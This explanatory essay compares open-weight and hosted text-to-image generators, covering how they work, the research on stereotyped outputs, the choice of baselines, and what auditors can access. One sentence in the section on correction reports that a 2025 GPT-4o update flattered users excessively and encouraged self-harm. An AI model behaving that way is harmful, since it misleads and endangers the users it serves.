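# Text-to-image generators and the spread of stereotypes: open-weight models compared with hosted services

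## How text-to-image generators work and how they are released

A text-to-image generator is a trained model, with the software around it, that turns a written prompt into a new image. Researchers built crude versions in the 2000s, but the results stayed blurry and cartoonish for years, as Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) recount in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. Convincing generators reached the general public in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

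Developers release text-to-image generators in two main ways. Some publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Others offer a hosted service, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and users reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface). OpenAI's DALL·E and its successors work this way. When a user asks for a picture of a person, both kinds of generator have to fill in many details that the user didn't specify.

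### One prompt, step by step

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) published the three-part design of Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) find the same three parts in most leading systems since, in their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*.

The prompt goes first to a text encoder, which converts the words into lists of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, using 400 million image-text pairs. The numbers for "doctor" are therefore partly shaped by the images that appeared with that word in the training data.

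The image-generating network then starts from a grid of random numbers, or pure noise, and cleans it up in steps. The developers used 50 steps when they evaluated the first version. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the grid, and the software removes some of it. The network also uses the encoded prompt at every step through cross-attention, a calculation that links regions of the emerging picture to particular words.

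All of this happens on a compressed version of the image. A 512-by-512-pixel image has 786,432 colour values, while the compressed grid has 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels. The compression reduces the computation enough for a good home graphics card to generate images.

Training runs the process backwards. The software compresses a real picture, adds a known amount of noise, and has the network predict that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Rombach and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

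$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added, $z_t$ the compressed picture after $t$ steps of noise, $\tau_\theta(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. The formula penalises only errors in predicting the noise, so it has no term for whether the doctors in the pictures resemble real doctors as a group.

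The prompt was underspecified because it gave no sex, age, skin colour or nationality. A sentence such as "the doctor came in" can leave these details open, but a photograph of a face cannot, because the decoder has to output a colour for every pixel. The picture is determined by the prompt, the weights and the random starting noise, which is generated from a number called the seed. Ghosh and Caliskan note that Stable Diffusion always returns the same picture for the same prompt and seed. A new seed gives a different doctor, so one picture of a male doctor is weak evidence of a skew. If 90 of 100 pictures made with different seeds show men, the pattern comes from the weights, or from the encoder or decoder, since skew can enter at any of the three stages.

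### Where the weights come from

A model's weights are hundreds of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. What the weights encode depends on the pictures used in training. For Stable Diffusion, those pictures came from LAION-5B, a public dataset (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022).

The team began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out images that had alt-text, the text that site owners attach to a picture for screen readers and search engines. They then used CLIP, an earlier model, to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. Filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The dataset contains whatever pictures and accompanying text people had put online, as long as CLIP scored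 the two as a match, so nobody in this process decided what a doctor should look like.

Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, and advised against deploying models trained on it without careful study of their biases. Stable Diffusion was already public by then, and their paper lists it among the dataset's uses. Stable Diffusion's developers in the CompVis group at LMU Munich trained it mainly on the English part of the dataset, and in later rounds kept only images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the output often defaults to white and Western cultures.

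Not every generator still works by removing noise. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o, which replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, as autoregressive. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word, and draws each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the pieces already in place:

$$p(x \mid y) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

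The first DALL·E, from 2021, also used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. GPT-4o may combine autoregression with diffusion. The best outside guess, according to the newsletter Interconnects, is that it drafts the picture autoregressively and a diffusion model then finishes it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes the company's flagship as a flow model. Flow matching is a variant of diffusion that takes a straighter path from noise to image and needs fewer steps, according to a course guide from the University of Virginia (2026).

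The choice of method changes the picture of the doctor less than one might expect. Here the model picks each piece partly by chance, instead of starting from random noise, but the probabilities for the pieces that make up the face still come from training.

### The releases of 2022

OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually. In April 2022 it opened a research preview to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users. A later company timeline puts their number at 200 and dates the preview to March. In May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that up to 1,000 people a week would join from a waiting list. A paid beta followed on 20 July. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI said it would invite a million people. Users would get a free monthly allowance and could buy about 460 more images for $15, or roughly three cents each. OpenAI ended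 the waiting list on 28 September, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) also reported. By that day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.

The London start-up Stability AI, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with CompVis, the company Runway and others, announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August and released the weights to the public on 22 August, as the news site ActuIA reported. DALL·E 2 dropped its waiting list five weeks later. The programmer Simon Willison described how Stable Diffusion's release differed from DALL·E's: "they released the whole thing" (Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

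The downloaded model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a gaming computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a licence that allowed commercial use, made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and had to accompany every copy. CompVis had listed spreading harmful stereotypes as a misuse of the model. But the licence was effective only to the extent that it was enforced, and Stability AI could not see what people did with the model on their own computers.

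### What surrounds a hosted model

In a hosted service, the image model is one of several programs that handle a prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers and blocklists that check the prompt, rewriting of the prompt by ChatGPT, and classifiers that check the finished picture. Three years later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes much the same system, with stronger models doing the checking, plus reviews of past conversations and invisible watermarks.

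| Layer | What it does | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes some images before training | Still has its effect, which sits in the weights |
| Prompt rewriting | Changes or expands the prompt before generation | Absent unless the user adds it |
| Input filters | Refuse or block certain prompts and uploads | Absent, or optional |
| Output filters | Check the picture and withhold some results | Sometimes part of the package; the user can switch them off |
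| Monitoring | Looks for misuse and suspends accounts | Absent |

Stable Diffusion came with an output filter that was on by default, and Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust its settings. They could do so because anyone who runs the released code can also edit it.

Most of these layers have little to do with stereotypes. A filter for nudity or violence allows a picture of a white male doctor, however often the model produces one, because it breaks no content policy. Prompt rewriting can affect stereotypes. If the system changes "a doctor" to "a South Asian woman doctor" before the prompt reaches the model, the picture changes without any change to the weights. Several providers have used rewriting in this way. A person who downloads the weights gets the model's defaults, without the provider's rewriting.

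### Mixed cases, and the models of late 2026

Many generators are available both as published weights and as a hosted service. Ideogram publishes the weights of Ideogram 4.0 and also sells access to the model at $60 to $100 per thousand images, depending on the quality setting. Stability AI offered both from the first day, with a website called DreamStudio for people who had no suitable computer. Midjourney, by contrast, is only hosted. Its maker publishes no weights, and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists no API for it.

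Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founding team had worked on Stable Diffusion, uses nearly the whole range of release methods. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model of 5.6 billion parameters that is available both as a download and through an API. The download includes a base version for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new images; third parties often do this. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a larger model, released on 3 December, that the public cannot download but companies can license to run on their own machines. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft all build on the company's models, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), and people who make a picture in one of those firms' apps may not know whose model produced it.

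"Stable Diffusion" or "FLUX" can refer to different systems. The same weights may run on a laptop with nothing added, or on a company's service with its own prompt rewriting and filters. Test results from one setup may not apply to the other.

Hosted models lead open-weight ones by a clear margin. Artificial Analysis shows people pairs of pictures and turns their votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In its ranking of late September 2026, models without public weights took the first seventeen places. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 came first and second and its older GPT Image 2 third, followed by xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in eighteenth place, ahead of Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev]. It trailed the leader by 160 points, so under the standard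 Elo formula voters would prefer the leader's picture about seven times in ten.

OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.6, in November, and Black Forest Labs rates FLUX 3 Image Klein above larger open-weight models, though only in its own internal tests. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version that Ghosh and Caliskan studied, ranked 162nd of 165 on the September list. Findings about the older models therefore describe software far below the current best.

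### Terms for judging the pictures

A stereotype is a widely shared, simplified belief about what members of a group are like or do. It can appear in generated pictures in two ways. A prompt that names a role may return mostly one group, such as men for "a doctor", or a prompt that names a group may repeatedly return the same clothes, poverty or scenery. Smith and colleagues call the first representation bias and the second stereotyping bias, and a generator can do well on one and badly on the other.

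A set of pictures can only be called skewed relative to a baseline, the distribution it is compared with. Common baselines are labour statistics, the training data and an equal split, and the choice can change the verdict. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data. The model amplified the skew in its training data, meaning that its outputs were more skewed than that baseline. If it had produced 25% women, there would have been no amplification relative to the training data, but the outputs would still have been far from an equal split. Amplification is a rate, so making ten times as many pictures doesn't change it and increases only the volume, the number of images that people make and see.

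The right baseline depends on what the pictures ought to show, which no measurement can settle. Smith and colleagues also found that much of the literature gives a target without saying how close the pictures must come to it.

The harm is mostly representational, which means it comes from how pictures depict a group or leave it out, rather than from someone losing a job, a loan or a service. If an image generator draws a hundred doctors and all of them are men, the worry is that people who see the pictures, including women, may come to think of that as normal.

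## The argument that cheap public generation spreads stereotypes

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues set out the argument about scale in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, which they posted as a preprint in 2022 and presented in 2023 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The same ten researchers restated the argument for policymakers in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published in November 2023.

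They don't number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Making pictures is cheap and takes no skill.
2. Ordinary prompts return stereotyped pictures, even when the prompt mentions no group at all.
3. People publish and reuse these pictures, often unaware of what the generator learned from.
4. Seeing stereotyped pictures again and again strengthens stereotypes, which lead to discrimination, hostility and sometimes violence.
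5. Neither users nor the companies that own the models can foresee or remove all of the stereotypes.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should conclude that easy public access to these generators spreads stereotypes, and the harm that comes with them, on a large scale.

### What the researchers tested and what they borrowed

Bianchi and colleagues tested two of these claims, that ordinary prompts return stereotypes and that nobody can fully get rid of them. The first claim has held up well. Bianchi and colleagues tested it with ten descriptions of people, ten occupations and a set of household objects, mostly on Stable Diffusion. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five generators with 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday life. In the 2.3 million pictures they kept, women appeared mostly in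 caring roles and men in technical or physical work.

The claim about removal is harder to judge, partly because it holds if even one stereotype survives, and with countless combinations of group, trait and setting, some always will. The important question is how much a user or a company can remove, and the evidence on that was mixed from the start. Stable Diffusion returned mostly dark-skinned faces even for "a white poor person". But DALL·E returned a range of skin tones for occupation prompts, which Bianchi and colleagues credit to OpenAI's safeguards. In the brief, they omit this result and write that DALL·E "performed similarly to Stable Diffusion". The omission is significant because occupations are where they had measured a skew against national statistics.

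The rest of the argument relies on other sources. The paper cites OpenAI's September 2022 announcement for the number of images, but that number is for DALL·E, while the paper's occupation figures are for Stable Diffusion. Multiplying the two would be a mistake, especially since DALL·E seemed to do better on these prompts. The paper also notes that users often have full rights to share and sell the images they make, and that people planned to use them in anything from children's books to news. The researchers didn't trace any images or ask users what they knew about the training data.

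The argument relies on psychology for its claims about the effects on viewers. In one cited paper, *Not yet human* (2008), Phillip Atiba Goff and colleagues showed in laboratory studies that Americans implicitly associate Black people with apes. The association affected what participants noticed and made them more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects. This is disturbing evidence of what a stereotype can do once people hold it, but much weaker evidence that people acquire the stereotype by looking at many pictures, which is what the argument needs. Another cited work, on perceived discrimination and the underuse of medical care, is even less relevant.

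Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object to any account on which exposure simply causes belief, because people also reason and draw on their own experience. In their example, though, a picture or a remark might make each person only very slightly less likely to apply for a job, and the effect across a whole group could still be serious. If that is right, the argument can hold even when the effects on individuals are very weak, provided that they are real and mostly in the same direction.

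### Two meanings of "amplify"

"Amplifies" in the paper's title can mean a higher rate of stereotyped pictures or a larger volume of them. Bianchi and colleagues mean the rate when they compare generated pictures of workers with labour statistics, but something closer to volume when they write about mass dissemination.

A little algebra keeps the two apart. If people make $N$ pictures, a share $r$ of them shows some group, and the baseline share is $b$, then the excess is

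$$E = N(r - b)$$

In the paper's most striking result, CLIP classed 99% of Stable Diffusion's "software developer" portraits as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. At that rate, 10,000 such portraits would include 4,300 more classed as white than if they matched the workforce (10,000 × (0.99 − 0.56)). With 100,000 portraits, the excess would be 43,000.

Either kind of amplification can occur without the other. If a researcher makes 100 highly skewed portraits at home and deletes them, the rate is extreme but the volume is almost zero. A popular generator that matched the workforce exactly would add 56,000 portraits of white developers for every 100,000 made, with no excess. A mild skew can also produce about as large an excess as a severe one if the generator is popular enough. A million portraits at 60% white give an excess of 40,000, nearly the same as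 100,000 portraits at 99%.

The low price of generation affects only the volume of images, $N$, while the experiments measure only the rate of stereotyping, $r$. The argument therefore requires evidence that the same generator has both a high rate and a high volume.

The rate can also rise without any single picture looking wrong. If a generator always draws whichever group holds most of the jobs in an occupation, each picture is a reasonable guess, but an occupation that is 56% white in reality becomes 100% white in its pictures. Something similar may be happening with gender. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated scenes, Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, although women hold 47.1% of American jobs. In seven of those 11 occupations, most workers are women.

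*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) found a looser version of the same pattern in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Both models roughly reproduced which occupations have more women, and the share of women in the pictures correlated strongly with the share in the workforce (0.84 and 0.87). But the shares in the pictures were often far off, coming within five percentage points of the real figure for only eight of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion.

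### What people would have used instead

The excess of 4,300 comes from comparing the generated portraits with the workforce. But without the generator, someone who needs a picture of a software developer for a website would have used a stock photograph, an image from a search engine, or no picture.

Those alternatives are also skewed. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the stock portraits people would otherwise have used show white developers. Replacing 10,000 of them with generated ones then adds 1,900 portraits of white developers rather than 4,300. When people would otherwise have used no picture, the generated one replaces nothing. Cheap generation matters most in these cases, because people use it to illustrate things they would have left plain.

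Naik and Nushi cite earlier work on image search, which found that an occupation with 50% women would show about 45% women in the results, a fairly small distortion. In their own comparison, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion did much worse than Google's image results from 2020. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses or housekeepers. For these models, at least, the switch from search to generation increased the distortion on average, though not for every job. Stable Diffusion showed women as a higher share of pilots and police officers than they are in the workforce, but Bianchi and colleagues, using a different prompt and an automatic classifier, report that its pilots skewed white and male.

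Bianchi and colleagues also respond to the point about substitutes. They searched Google for "African man and his mansion" and found a man in opulent African dress in front of an ornate house. Given nearly the same words, Stable Diffusion produced a simple or broken-down building. They conclude that the generator falls below the standards that govern stock photographs. A single search is weak evidence as a measurement, but it does show that a better picture existed on the web and that the model still failed to produce anything like it.

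### Pictures that nobody sees

People make many pictures that they never publish. Someone may generate twenty portraits, keep one and delete the rest, but figures such as OpenAI's 4 billion images a week include all twenty.

Whether deleted pictures matter depends on how representational harm is defined. Chien and Danks define it as a harmful change in someone's mind, so a picture that nobody looks at does none. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue instead that a system further entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment it produces a harmful representation of a group, whatever anyone comes to believe later.

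They wrote about systems that produce language, and deliberately looked at individual outputs rather than distributions. Their view applies quite well to a picture that shows a group as poor or dangerous. It applies badly to the portraits of software developers, because one portrait of a white developer is not harmful and the problem appears only across the set.

The argument about scale relies on repeated exposure, so it can't make much use of this view. Its formula should count how often pictures are seen rather than how many are made. One portrait on a news site with 100,000 readers would then count for more than 10,000 portraits on somebody's hard drive. But if developers collect generated pictures and train new models on them, as some researchers fear according to Nizam and Davis (2026) in *Who Defines Fairness?*, a picture that few people saw could still affect what later generators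 draw.

### Which baseline is right

For occupations, Bianchi and colleagues compare the pictures with the American workforce. They say they chose this comparison because Americans constructed the training data and because race and gender have great social weight in the United States. They want to know whether the model has absorbed the official American categories, which they don't regard as objectively true.

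For household objects, they switch to a global baseline. They found that 99% of pictures of a "front door" resembled the North American version more than the Asian or African one, and object that most of the world's front doors are outside North America. That objection is fair, but a global baseline would also suit software developers, since people all over the world use these generators. The inconsistency probably doesn't exaggerate their case. White people surely make up less than 56% of the world's developers, so a global baseline would make the excess of white developers in the images larger.

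An equal split between men and women is the other common benchmark, and using it can reverse a verdict. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by their share of women in Finland, and noted that some would fall into a different group in another country. For jobs in which more than 90% of workers are women, Ideogram drew women in 98.3% of its pictures and DALL·E 3 in 46.8%. Ideogram is much closer to the workforce share, but DALL·E 3 is much closer to an equal split. For jobs that Finnish men and women hold about equally, the two benchmarks are nearly the same, and DALL·E 3 fell far short of both by drawing women only 3.2% of the time.

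So is any of these the correct baseline? Naik and Nushi warn that matching the workforce doesn't make a generator fair, because bias helped to shape the workforce; it only means that the generator isn't making things worse. Smith and colleagues found that researchers seldom defend an equal split either. Nizam and Davis think there is no single answer, and propose that users choose a target and declare it, so that others can check the pictures against it. They measure the distance as

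$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the pictures and $q_i$ its share in the target. Applied to the software developers, sorted into white and non-white, this gives 0.37 against the American workforce and 0.48 against an equal split. The 99% result is bad by either standard. Disagreements about baselines matter much more for generators with milder skews.

Some of the most memorable examples in the paper have no baseline for comparison, because there are no official statistics on thugs or attractive people. When Stable Diffusion draws "a thug" with dark skin, the association is ugly, but nobody can say how much it exaggerates the truth. Bianchi and colleagues would reply that there is no truth of that kind to match, and that asking for "the face of a poor person" is already a mistake.

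Counting the men and women in generated images also misses differences in how they are portrayed, even when the baseline is clear. In *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), a study of three generators, the men looked older and the women smiled more, differences that would remain even if the images showed equal numbers of each.

### Harm without ill intent

Image generators can spread stereotypes even when nobody means harm, whereas most worries about the misuse of AI involve someone who does, such as a fraudster or a propagandist. For example, a teacher who needs a picture for a worksheet might type "software developer", get a picture of a white man and print it. The teacher has done nothing wrong and probably couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because a skew shows up only across many pictures, not in a single one.

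The usual remedies therefore don't work well here. Providers can suspend users who break the rules, but the teacher broke none. Stable Diffusion's licence made users responsible for using the model ethically, which is little help to users who can't see the problem. Bianchi and colleagues are a bit inconsistent, because they say no one can expect ordinary users to be as careful as researchers, but then urge those users not to use the generators in any application with real-world effects.

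In the brief they put more of the burden on policymakers, companies and researchers. They warn policymakers not to rely on technical fixes, and ask them to learn how biased pictures lead to real harm and to support research on social bias and power. They also call for "critical reflection on the release and use" of generators, but propose no specific rule. They don't say whether models that anyone can download should be treated differently from those kept on a company's servers.

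## What open release and hosting change for auditors and for correction

How a generator is released affects what outsiders can learn about its stereotypes and how far a correction spreads. Downloadable weights are better for auditing, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. Hosting makes correction much faster if the company is willing to do it.

### What an auditor can get at

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and look at the results. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as the training data, documentation and internal test results.

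Hosted services mostly give outsiders black-box access, which lets them test prompts and see the results, while downloading a model gives them white-box access to its weights. Neither necessarily comes with the training data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats datasets, code and weights as parts that a developer can publish or withhold separately. Publishing the data is uncommon even among open models, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Without the data, auditors can't tell whether a generator amplifies the skew in its training images or only copies it.

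| | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Possible for as long as somebody keeps the files | Possible only while the provider runs that version |
| Prompt that reaches the model | The auditor controls it | The provider may rewrite it and may not show the result |
| Weights | Open to inspection and experiment | Closed |
| Training data | Available only if the developer publishes them too | Usually closed |
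| Cost | A suitable computer and its running time | A fee for each picture |
| Rules | A licence that is hard to enforce on private computers | Terms of service, which the provider can enforce by closing accounts |
| Updates | The auditor decides when to change version | The provider decides, sometimes without notice |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible prompts to test, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. An auditor who sees only outputs can't study the filters separately from the model. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs for it without fixing the underlying flaw.

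Suppose a hosted service returns 70% white faces for "software developer". The weights alone might produce that share, or they might produce 99% while a rewriting program adds some other ethnicity to 29% of the prompts (0.71 × 0.99 is about 0.70). Anyone who types "software developer" gets the same mix either way. But if the rewriting program leaves "a team at a whiteboard fixing a bug" unchanged, the second service may draw almost only white people for that prompt. An auditor could discover this by trying many prompts, but wouldn't know in advance which ones to try. With the weights and the rewriting rules, the auditor could tell the two cases apart by comparing images generated with and without rewriting.

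*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and says AI systems suit black-box tests well because auditors can easily query them repeatedly and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This matters a lot for stereotypes, since the public sees what the whole service produces. Auditors can establish from outputs alone that a service returns skewed pictures, but to find out why, they usually need the weights, and often the data.

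### Tests that nobody can repeat

OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and it removed both from the API on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Notebookcheck reported that DALL·E was then due to leave ChatGPT as well. Outsiders can therefore no longer use the ordinary API to check Bianchi and colleagues' results for DALL·E or the DALL·E 3 results in *The Digital Mirror*. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team, but few research groups are likely to have the budget.

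The models that replaced DALL·E have also been available only briefly. A version of gpt-image-2 dated 21 April 2026 is due to shut down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months later, and OpenAI promises only three months' notice for image models. Academic publishing is slow enough that a hosted model may be gone before a study of it comes out. Companies that resell other firms' models also retire them. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* lists Google's Imagen 3 and 4 as deprecated in Adobe products from June 2026, and includes low usage and expired contracts among the possible reasons for removing a model.

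An unannounced change to a hosted service can be worse for an auditor than the announced retirement of a model. If 90% of the doctors a service draws are men in January and 75% are in June, the difference might come from new weights, a new rewriting rule or a new filter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often need continued access to a model that doesn't change. It also describes how hard it is to tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface was responsible when a closed system refuses a request.

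In 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where people had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month. AI safety experts had been asking the site why it hosted a model implicated in making child sexual abuse material, as they recount in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). But the weights stayed on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivative models, and a user named ZXC172 uploaded an archival copy to Hugging Face as *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. Researchers can therefore still run the old tests on the old weights, and can compare file checksums to make sure that a copy is genuine.

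Only people who have the files get this advantage. DeepInfra, which runs open models for customers, says on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page that it now sends requests for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a different model, SDXL-Turbo, because of low usage. Because the requests still work, a researcher who missed the notice would attribute the resulting pictures to the wrong model.

### The dataset that went away and came back

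LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion, was for a time the best example of outside-the-box access to a major generator. On 19 December 2023 its makers withdrew it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. (Many of those links were probably dead already.)

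The withdrawal had nothing to do with stereotypes, but it left people who studied them without an official copy for more than eight months. Researchers who want the new version have to state their affiliation and accept conditions. The new version also differs slightly from the data Stable Diffusion was trained on. One edition omits about 1.1% of the original entries, and a stricter one omits about 3% to remove most of the sexual content. These omissions hardly affect a count of men and women among pictures of doctors, but they could matter a lot to someone studying why generators sexualise women, because the stricter edition lacks many of the pictures that might explain it.

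This episode supports both sides of the debate about openness. Thiel could find the links because the dataset was public, and nobody outside OpenAI could have made the same check on DALL·E's training data. But LAION couldn't recall the copies that people already had. It could only ask them to delete the data or clean it by comparing their lists with the new one. The cleaning also didn't change any model trained on the old dataset. Basdevant and colleagues point out that there seems to be no simple way to remove a piece of training data from a model without retraining it.

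### Money and permission

The cost of hosted services is a barrier mainly for big studies. At DALL·E 2's launch price of $15 for about 460 images, 1,000 pictures of doctors cost $33, and a sample of that size gives the share of men to within about three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues kept 2.3 million pictures for their study of everyday prompts. Those pictures would have cost $75,000 at the same price. Someone with the weights still has to pay for a graphics card and electricity, but can leave the computer running for a month.

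Hosted services can also stop an auditor by suspending their account. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI developers in early 2024. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending accounts most often. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it could reproduce copyrighted images, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Their evidence comes mostly from colleagues who had chosen to do such research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred.

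It is unclear how much of this applies to audits of stereotypes. Most of the prohibited work that Longpre and colleagues discuss involves getting past safeguards, which an auditor who asks for a thousand images of doctors isn't doing. The risk is greater for someone who tests prompts about slurs or sexualised bodies, or who tries to get round the prompt rewriting to see what the model produces without it.

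Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, so that the company wouldn't choose who examines its system. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper.

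Campaigners in the United States also asked for a copyright exemption so that researchers could study harmful outputs of generative AI, including biased ones. It would have exempted the researchers from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thought the petition was aimed at the wrong law because the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself.

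That left voluntary promises. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if somebody else does. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. People who test a downloaded model on their own computer don't need such a safe harbour to keep their access.

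### How far a correction spreads

When a host changes its model or its prompt rewriting, it can change the pictures for all its users at once, as OpenAI and Google have both done with pictures of people. It can also undo a change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It couldn't have recalled gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

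Anyone can modify a model with published weights to reduce its stereotyping. A university could reduce the skew in the model's images and share the result without asking the original developer. Some debiasing methods are possible only with the weights. If the company running a hosted service sees no problem, users can do little more than add words to their own prompts or complain.

But users have to choose a repaired version, and this makes an enormous difference. Take the portraits of software developers again, 99% of which CLIP classed as white, against 56% of the American workforce. Imagine a fix that lowers the share to 70%. If $a$ is the fraction of pictures that people make with the fix, the excess in every 10,000 portraits is

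$$E(a) = 10{,}000 \times (0.99 - 0.29a - 0.56) = 4{,}300 - 2{,}900a$$

If a host gives everyone the fix, the excess falls from 4,300 to 1,400. If only 20% of a downloadable model's users adopt it, and all users make the same number of pictures, the overall share is 93.2% and the excess is 3,720. A host could reduce the excess as much by giving everyone a weaker fix that lowered the share by only six percentage points.

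In this example, the hosted service produces a smaller excess than the downloadable model unless the host delays the fix for a very long time. Suppose people make 10,000 portraits a month with each kind of generator, and 20% of the downloadable model's users adopt the fix at once. Over a year, the excess from the downloadable model is 44,640. The hosted service's excess is lower than that even if the host waits nine months to apply the fix. If the host never applies it, the hosted service's excess is 51,600, which is higher than the downloadable model's.

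The 20% is invented, and the excess depends on how many pictures are made with the fix rather than how many people install it. Many people reach open models through apps. If one app accounts for 60% of the pictures and its maker installs the fix, the excess drops to 2,560 without any action by users. A model's developer can also build the fix into the next release, so that new users get it automatically, but the old version remains in use.

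### Who should set the default

These numbers are a reason to keep models hosted. A teacher who wants a picture for a worksheet won't look for a fix, so only a better default can help. A company that hosts its model could use its records to measure the rate and volume of stereotyped pictures, which the developer of a downloadable model normally can't do. Other people may also modify a downloadable model several times, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

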